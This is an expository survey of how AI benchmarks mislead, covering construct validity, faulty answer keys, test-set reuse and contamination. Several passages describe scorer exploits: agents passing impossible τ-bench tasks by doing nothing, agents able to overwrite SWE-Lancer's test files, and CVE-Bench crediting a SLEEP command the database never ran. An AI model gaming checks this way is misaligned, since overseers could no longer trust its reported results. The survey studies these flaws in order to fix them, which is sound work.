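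The token limit also affects estimates of progress. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates the leading models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

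### Hardware and model providers

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, extra capacity mostly prevented crashes on tasks the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it helped the agent solve more tasks. In one statistical task, for example, some models begin by installing large software packages, which exhausts the memory under a strict limit, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

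Scores for open models can vary far more, because many companies offer these models online and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on the same models through different providers. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some and below 40% through others. Some providers cut answers short or rejected requests when they were busy, and Epoch AI counted these failures as wrong answers. The resulting scores are a fair measure of the service a customer would get from that provider, but a poor measure of the model. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before it publishes a score.

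Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set new limits. In version 4.0, every task has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. The organisers number their versions so that users can tell which scores remain comparable. A change in the first digit means the tasks or resources have changed and testers must run the models again, while a change in the second means they only need to re-mark the old attempts.

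## Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. In one kind of item from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly and misses that the passage leaves the question open. Adding more items like this would not show which explanation is right. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. Companies often report this score as their only bias result when they release a model.

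### The parts of construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can check directly. They look for several kinds of evidence, and most of these carry over to AI:

- **Face validity:** the test looks like a test of the construct. GSM8K has this for school mathematics, because anyone who reads the problems recognises them.
- **Content validity:** the items cover every important aspect of the construct. Raji and colleagues criticise GLUE, a suite named for general language understanding, for leaving out pragmatics (how context changes what a sentence means) and for handling negation poorly.
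- **Convergent validity:** the results agree with other tests of the same construct. A model that beats most others on one mathematics benchmark should beat most of them on another.
- **Discriminant validity:** the results agree less with tests of other constructs. BBQ's accuracy score does badly here.
- **Predictive validity:** the results predict later performance. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that pupils sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a score on AIME problems would not predict how a model copes with large numbers.

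Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a test score, whereas some theorists treat it as a property of the test itself. The inference-based view suits AI benchmarks better, because the same GSM8K score can be good evidence about a model's ability to solve school word problems but poor evidence about its logical reasoning.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

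Bean and colleagues looked for evidence of validity in research on language models. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 papers. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
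|---|---|
| The paper defines the construct | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| The designers used only items that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| The designers relied partly on such convenience samples | another 27.0% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

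About 59% of the benchmarks had either no definition or a contested one (the first two rows combined). A contested definition is not always the designer's fault, since people disagree about what "harmlessness" means, but readers need to know which meaning the designer chose. The last figure is based on a loose count, because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones.

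The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, so its findings apply more to academic practice than to the tests in a typical product announcement.

### The argument against general benchmarks

Better definitions and sampling would fix many of these weaknesses. Raji and colleagues argue that for one class of benchmark they would not be enough. Their target is the benchmark that claims to measure a general ability, such as "language understanding" or "visual understanding". They compare it to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, and whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

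1. A general ability applies to an open-ended range of situations, while a benchmark is a finite set of items.
2. A finite set might represent that range if designers chose the tasks systematically, from a theory of the ability. In practice they use what is available. GLUE's designers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped tasks with licensing problems, complex formats or too little room for improvement. ImageNet's designers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words built for another purpose, and ended up with many dog breeds alongside "New Zealand beach".
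3. Every dataset also reflects a particular place and viewpoint. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE covers only English.
4. A high score therefore shows that a system can do the chosen tasks in the chosen setting. It does not show that the system has the general ability.

People still draw general conclusions from benchmark results. When a Microsoft model beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE in 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

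The first premise proves little by itself, since a driving test is also finite and still gives some evidence of how a person drives on other roads. The argument depends mostly on the second, which describes how people have built benchmarks, not how they must build them. A designer could start from a theory of language and sample tasks from it. Raji and colleagues doubt that this would justify a claim to generality, because the third premise would still hold, and they compare adding tasks to adding rooms to the museum. They would keep benchmarks for concrete tasks with a stated context. For broader questions they recommend other methods, such as analysing a system's errors, comparing its results across groups of people, and removing its components one at a time to see what each contributes.

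### Whether correlated scores show a general ability

One reply is that the choice of tasks may hardly matter. If models that do well on one test also do well on most others, even an arbitrary set of tests can indicate how models would do on tests that nobody ran. Psychologists use similar reasoning to infer general intelligence from correlations between people's test scores, and the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on similar correlations between models' scores.

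Models that score well on one task tend to score well on others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two earlier studies of this pattern. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks among 29 models, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. Ilić and Gignac found 0.73 among 591 models, and a single general factor, a hidden variable that statisticians infer from the way scores rise and fall together, accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

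Such a factor need not be an ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, scores in reading, arithmetic and sprinting would all correlate, because older children are better at all three. Kearns suspected that size has a similar effect among language models, and tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between the groups was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the performance that each model's number of parameters predicted, so size explains only some of the correlation.

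Kearns next tried to recover the abilities behind the scores. The standard approach, factor analysis, writes a model's scores $x$ as

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $f$ contains the hidden abilities, $L$ sets how much each task depends on each ability, and $e$ is error peculiar to a task. If the tasks have convergent and discriminant validity, tasks of the same kind depend heavily on the same ability and other tasks depend on it less. Kearns added the assumption that abilities grow with the number of parameters $n$:

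$$f = w \log n + \varepsilon$$

Here $w$ sets how fast each ability grows, and $\varepsilon$ covers differences between models of the same size. Kearns also assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises.

The standard analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns's version found three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mattered most for tasks such as counting objects, the second for tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the third for keeping track of changes over many steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor was a stand-in for size.

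The results only partly support that conclusion. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve but left size out, the analysis still found three main factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the general factor. Kearns's abilities also predicted scores on unseen groups of tasks better than an earlier method in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The number of abilities found evidently depends on the assumptions of the analysis, so this attempt to quantify construct validity does not settle whether models have one general ability or several.

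If a strong general factor makes a "reasoning" test rank models just as a "knowledge" test does, nobody can tell from the rankings whether the first measures reasoning. Desai and colleagues compared rankings of 53 models on 48 benchmarks, after removing eight that were saturated or whose results depended on answer formatting. Rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed about as closely across the two groups as within each. Benchmarks for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often ranked models differently from other benchmarks of the same name, and some correlations were negative. This may be because a word like "bias" covers several different things, rather than because the tests are badly made.

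Benchmarks with the same scoring format also tended to rank models alike, and in the statistical analysis this effect was about twice as strong as that of sharing a construct (0.275 against 0.138). Benchmarks graded by a language model formed a separate cluster.

The evidence suggests that some benchmarks measure what their names say. One is OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Its rankings correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to do worse on over-refusal tests, as one would expect if these tests measure excessive caution.

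Correlated scores are therefore a partial answer to Raji and colleagues. They support the claim that one model is stronger than another across many tests, even if the designers chose the tests haphazardly, but not the claim that it is stronger at reasoning in particular. They also can't reveal a gap that all the tests share, such as a lack of languages other than English.

### Wrong answer keys

A test can also fail simply because its reference answers are wrong. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems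 and removed 12. The hardest tier was no worse than the rest, with errors in 19 of its 50 problems, compared with 128 of the other 300. If every error had made the expected answer wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly could have scored at most 58% on the old version.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. An automated auditor flagged 279 of the 1,047 reference answers (26.6%) as likely errors, and physicians agreed with it in all seven of their reviews. For some items, the correct response was that no answer was available, so a model that gave this response would have been marked wrong.

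Error rates like these depend on which items the auditors check. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a benchmark of questions about long documents, but its corrections come from questions that one system had answered confidently and got no credit for. Wrong answer keys are common among such questions, so checking them finds errors efficiently, but estimating the error rate of the whole benchmark requires a random sample. Auditors also need to know how many errors they miss. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a volunteer who checked picture labels accepted 29% of the labels already known to be wrong, though the check included only about 15 of them. The same paper found that strictly selecting pictures that models fail on leaves mostly wrong labels and scenes with several objects. Humanity's Last Exam used a similar filter. Among its items that failed a first check, reviewers in *HLE-Verified*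 (2026) rejected or doubted the answers more often than the questions, and the explanations most often.

Errors in one benchmark can carry over to later ones, because designers copy old items into new tests. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for errors in the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks. An item is suspicious if strong models get it wrong and weak ones get it right, and item-response theory gives a way to measure how suspicious it is. Of the 200 items that their indicator ranked highest, 95% had wrong labels. The method therefore works as a first check that takes little effort, but it doesn't estimate how many wrong labels remain further down the list.

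### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a way to get the right answer without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. Multiple-choice questions are especially prone to shortcuts, and testers often look for them by showing a model the options without the question. A right answer under these conditions does not always show a shortcut, because the model may have inferred the question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) discusses an item whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or it might infer from the other three not degrading that the question is about recycling, which is roughly what the question tests. *BenchMarker* therefore also has models guess the missing question, and counts a shortcut only if they choose the right option but guess the wrong question.

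Removing the image from a medical image question shows whether a model can answer without it. *MedQA-MM* (2026) reports audits of six such datasets and repairs to items whose text gave away the answer. The paper claims only to have reduced the shortcuts it tested for, and it advises designers to document the remaining risks. In hard science problems, a model may find the answer by trying many numbers or by recalling a formula. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) counts this as a shortcut if it replaces an essential step of the derivation that the problem is meant to test. Such a shortcut may not matter to someone who needs only the answer, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the model can derive results.

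Some tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for AI agents, are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent should recognise this and leave the booking alone, but the scoring program checks only that the booking database has not changed. In an audit of the benchmark, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline section. An agent built on GPT-4o, which did try to help the customers, scored 35%.

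### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions an agent benchmark must meet. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. A benchmark fails this condition when an agent that does nothing succeeds. Outcome validity means that the scoring program reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. A benchmark fails this condition when faulty code passes incomplete tests, as happens in SWE-bench.

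They turned these conditions into a checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks and on their own experience, and applied it to ten. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The effects could be large:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | up to 38 points too high |
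| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | 100% possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Random tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The scoring ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model grader accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

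The SWE-Lancer result shows that cheating was possible, but not that any published score came from cheating. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are better evidence that reported results were wrong, because they come from rechecking the work of actual agents.

The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the intruder makes a database pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the contents from the delays. The benchmark checked the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP. An agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in its request, even if the database never carried it out, which inflated performance by about 33 percentage points. In trial runs, agents passed one kind of attack suspiciously often, which revealed a second fault. The agents were supposed to trick the website into contacting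 a forbidden server, but they could contact it themselves.

Under the checklist, designers should also clear away leftover files between tasks, keep the answers where agents cannot reach them, and prove that each task is possible by writing a program that solves it. They should investigate odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones. If they can't remove a fault, they should estimate how much it changes the scores.

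### A validity argument for GSM8K

A checklist helps a tester find faults in a benchmark, but the tester still has to justify the claim they draw from the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka take a four-step procedure for this from educational testing: state the intended inference, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit the evidence. Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K against their own recommendations fits these steps well.

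"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" presented GSM8K's school arithmetic problems as a probe of informal reasoning. A reader could infer from a high score that a model can solve problems of this kind or, more ambitiously, that it can reason logically.

Both inferences require varied problems, correct reference answers, and a model that has not been trained on the test. The reasons models fail also matter, because a model might set up a problem correctly and then make a multiplication error.

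The designers had every answer double-checked, gave their contractors a diverse set of starting prompts, and gave their model a calculator to limit arithmetic slips. But the calculator was not part of the benchmark, so other testers could leave it out and get different scores. The designers did not test reworded problems, analyse the types of error, or separately measure reading comprehension and logical reasoning, which they named as the sources of difficulty. Models later did markedly worse on a fresh set of similar problems, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals.

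Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, with some doubt about later scores because of the leaked problems. They do not extend this judgment to logical reasoning. A developer who wanted to claim that GSM8K measures logical reasoning would need more evidence, for example that models with high GSM8K scores also do well on logic puzzles without numbers, and that the two tests' rankings of models agree more closely with each other than with the ranking from a test of factual recall.

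## Reusing one test set, and why rankings held up

Even a test set with sound items and correct answers can become misleading through reuse. Developers usually test a system repeatedly, keeping the changes that raise the score and dropping the rest. Some of those changes improve the system in general, but others only suit the test items, so the score can rise faster than the system's ability. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if nobody has trained on the items or seen the answers.

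Statisticians would keep a test set locked away to prevent reuse, but benchmark organisers put theirs online. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, and more than 15,000 papers report results on it, according to Moritz Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Each paper may have involved many more unpublished tests.

### The error when models are fixed in advance

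Reuse does little harm if researchers choose all their models before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this case. For one model and $n$ independent items, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured accuracy is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $k$ models, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this equal to a tolerated risk $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

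$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 items and a 5% risk, the error is at most 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million. Because $k$ is inside a logarithm, testing a thousand times as many models adds less than one percentage point.

### The error when earlier scores guide later choices

This calculation fails when developers use earlier scores to decide what to test next. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the problem with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each set has a true accuracy of 50%, but about half score slightly higher by luck, averaging 50.4%. The contestant keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept set is right slightly more often than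 not, and the vote combines these small advantages, so the final submission scores about 57%, though it would still score 50% on new questions.

The false gain of 7 points is three times the bound for a thousand models fixed in advance. An attack like this can produce an error on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, so quadrupling the number of guesses roughly doubles the gain.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what contestants can learn from the leaderboard. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, a team whose best score is 80% would still see 80% after submitting a version that scored 80.6%, but would see 81% after one that scored 81.3%, because the Ladder rounds published scores to the nearest point. The displayed score can change only about 100 times, however many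 versions the team submits, so the team cannot combine thousands of tiny differences.

The error in the best displayed score is then at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Ignoring the constant factor, this bound is about 12 points for a thousand submissions on 10,000 items and 13 points for a million. The bound is loose, but it grows only slightly as submissions accumulate. In a simulated attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the Ladder's error stayed small while an ordinary leaderboard became badly biased.

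Organisers may struggle to choose a margin, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it to one paired standard error. They used this version to replay 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and the top ten barely changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay mainly showed that the rule does little harm when contestants compete honestly. A contestant with several accounts can get more feedback than the rule is meant to allow. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

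### The ImageNet replication

The attack shows what could happen to a benchmark. To find out what researchers had done to theirs, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and ran existing models on them (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

They tried to repeat the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals, and hired workers on the same online labour market. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those belonging to a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it became its selection frequency. The team mixed in original ImageNet pictures to measure their selection frequencies, then chose 10,000 new pictures with a similar distribution of frequencies in each class. They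 compared models' results on the new pictures with their results on ImageNet's 50,000-picture validation set, which most researchers had used both to develop and to test their models.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
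|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The loss in accuracy was equivalent to about five years of progress. The best model would have met an 80% accuracy requirement on the old pictures but not on the new ones.

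Recht and colleagues considered three explanations: chance, adaptive overfitting, and a difference between the old and new pictures. Chance could account for only about one point with 10,000 pictures. If adaptive overfitting were the cause, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because their developers had more earlier scores to learn from. Instead, the results followed

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

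Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10 it corresponded to 1.69 points, so the later models' advantage grew even more.

That leaves the pictures. The team made two more test sets from the same pool, this time favouring pictures that more workers had selected:

| How the team chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
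|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three sets, even though the labels were correct in all of them. Frequencies are hard to match exactly with about ten judgements per picture. Some pictures that ten workers happened to favour would be less popular with a hundred, so the matched set was probably harder than one would expect from its measured frequency.

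This is strong evidence that the ranking reflected real progress, but it does not rule out adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Researchers would need old and new test items drawn at random from the same pool to detect this.

### Scores in 120 Kaggle contests

Kaggle contests provide such items. The organisers usually divide the test set at random into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. Contestants submit answers for both but see only their public scores until the end. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, used a similar split and drew 44,014 submissions, according to *Datasets*.

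*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Overfitting to the public items should have made public scores higher than private ones. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Even a contest with more than 35,000 submissions showed little sign of overfitting.

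Five contests had larger gaps, but all five had unusual test sets. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. Another had only 90 public items, a third had 209 private items, a fourth had 100 private items, and the fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

The best entries showed some signs of mild overfitting. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point higher on the public items than on the private ones. In several contests, statistical tests also found more gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, though with very large test sets even a tiny gap is detectable. Tuning on a smaller scale may be riskier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training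 settings and found overfitting in about 40% of them.

The Kaggle results are evidence about scores more than rankings. Roelofs and colleagues left out rank changes because entries with almost equal scores can change places by chance. Together with the ImageNet replication, the study suggests that reuse distorted scores much less than small changes in how people selected test items did.

### Why the worst case did not happen

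Unlike someone running the random-guessing attack, researchers tend to build on a method only if it clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that this resembles the Ladder, even when no organiser enforces such a rule.

A test set with more possible answers is also harder to overfit. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is rarely right, and each score reveals little about the hidden labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that the number of submissions needed for a given false gain grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet started from a good model and gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. A researcher would be unlikely to do this by accident.

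Models also make similar mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If two models succeed on nearly the same pictures, luck affects their scores in nearly the same way, so testing the second adds little risk of a misleading result. Mania and colleagues calculated that, for models fixed in advance, this similarity allows about four times as many tests at the same level of error.

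These protections are weaker when a benchmark has a few hundred yes-or-no items and an automated program submits thousands of variants. The organiser would then have good reason to limit feedback or keep a second test set for the final comparison.

### Hardt's argument for rankings

*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) provides the strongest support for Hardt's view that rankings, not scores, are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. Salaudeen and Hardt built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but deliberately different in most other ways. They selected pictures from a noisy web crawl by their captions, without having people check each picture. When they trained the main ImageNet designs from scratch on the new data, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

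Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that may explain why rankings survive when scores do not. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty, that difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that each classifier has a single skill level $s$. Its accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Harder pictures raise $\mu$ and lower every score, but the classifier with more skill still wins.

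Rankings can survive wrong labels for a similar reason. If a tenth of the answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong at random, a model with 90% true accuracy scores 82% and one with 80% scores 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first. According to the Max Planck Institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group has proved that when annotators are unreliable, it is best for a benchmark to use only one label per item. An organiser with a fixed budget should therefore label more items instead of paying several people to label each one, though this would be poor advice for someone who needs an accurate score.

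### Where rankings fail to transfer

The argument works only if one kind of skill determines success on both tests. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) gives a counterexample. It used networks trained on ImageNet to judge how similar two pictures look to people. The judgements improved with ImageNet accuracy up to a point, then got worse. Shallow networks, and networks whose training had stopped early, agreed best with people. A good classifier probably learns to ignore differences that people notice but that do not affect the class, such as blur.

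Whether rankings hold up also depends on whether researchers retrain the models. Salaudeen and Hardt compared designs after training each one afresh on the new data. People who download a finished model often use it as it is, so its success depends on what its developer trained it on. *LOVM* (2023) studied how to choose among models that connect pictures with text. The true order of the models changed from one dataset to another, so a single ranking by ImageNet accuracy was an unreliable guide to the best model for a particular dataset.

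This problem is worse for language models because outsiders seldom know what is in the training data. Suppose model A would beat model B by 5 points on school word problems if both had been trained equally on such problems, but B's developer added many similar problems to its training data and B gained 8 points. B would then lead by 3 points, even if no test items leaked. A might still lead on a mathematics test in a format that neither developer prepared for.

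Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing, so that all of them have had the same practice. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set. Before this practice, the models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. Afterwards, the two rankings agreed much more closely, which suggests that unequal preparation had caused part of the disagreement.

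Language-model rankings still have some value without this correction. Desai and colleagues found that rankings broadly agreed across reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, but much less across tests of bias and safety. However, the ImageNet results do not necessarily apply to language models, especially when a leaderboard combines many tasks and its order depends on how the organiser weights them.

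Giving every model the same practice also changes what the ranking measures. It then shows which model does best after equal preparation, which a researcher comparing training methods, or a company planning to fine-tune a model on its own data, would want to know. A customer who will use the model as sold should prefer the ranking without extra practice, if the test resembles the customer's own work.

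## Leaked questions, gaming and tests that become too easy

Unequal preparation is one of several things that can make a language model's score misleading. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 studies of what goes wrong in benchmarking, and their list includes contaminated data, gaming and misaligned incentives. Four of these problems are easy to confuse, because each produces a score that is too high:

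| Problem | What happens | Would new items of the same kind expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contain test items or close copies of them | Yes, if memory was raising the score |
| Training on the test task | The developer trains the model on many similar tasks, without using the test items | No, the score stays high |
| Selective reporting | The developer tests several versions and publishes only the best result | Partly, because the share of the lead that came from luck disappears |
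| Exploiting the scorer | The system gets credit without doing the task | Only if the new items also close the loophole |

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. It covers selective reporting, exploiting scorers, and training on the test task to raise a score. Contamination often happens by accident, when a program that collects web pages picks up a copy of the test, and the law does not apply in those cases.

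### A fresh copy of GSM8K

The most direct check for contamination is to write new items that closely match the old ones and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K's school word problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their company, Scale AI, had people write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write new ones that took a similar number of steps. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the team dropped any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, the 1,205 that survived this and later checks became GSM1k.

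A fall in scores on GSM1k would mean little if its new problems were harder than the old ones. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so GSM1k was probably no harder and perhaps slightly easier.

Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to lose more, as one would expect if they had memorised parts of it. But Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so its old score had exaggerated a real ability.

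A model whose score does not drop on fresh questions may still have trained on the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also memorised some of them. Fresh questions can therefore show how much contamination inflated a score, but they cannot rule out contamination.

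### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs that had become the standard coding test. It said the benchmark had faulty tests and was contaminated, and advised other developers to stop reporting scores on it too.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of the 138, 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required an unstated detail of the programmers' own solution, as in the Pylint example. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description left out, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. One task came from a change to SymPy, a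 mathematics program, that had repaired three faults, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often repaired that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the option and the Django version that introduced it, both of which appear in Django's release notes.

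To see how far the problem went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each, changing its approach as it went. A chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the two lines that fix Django's login function. Gemini needed only a task's identification number to reproduce such details. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given them away, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for such leaks.

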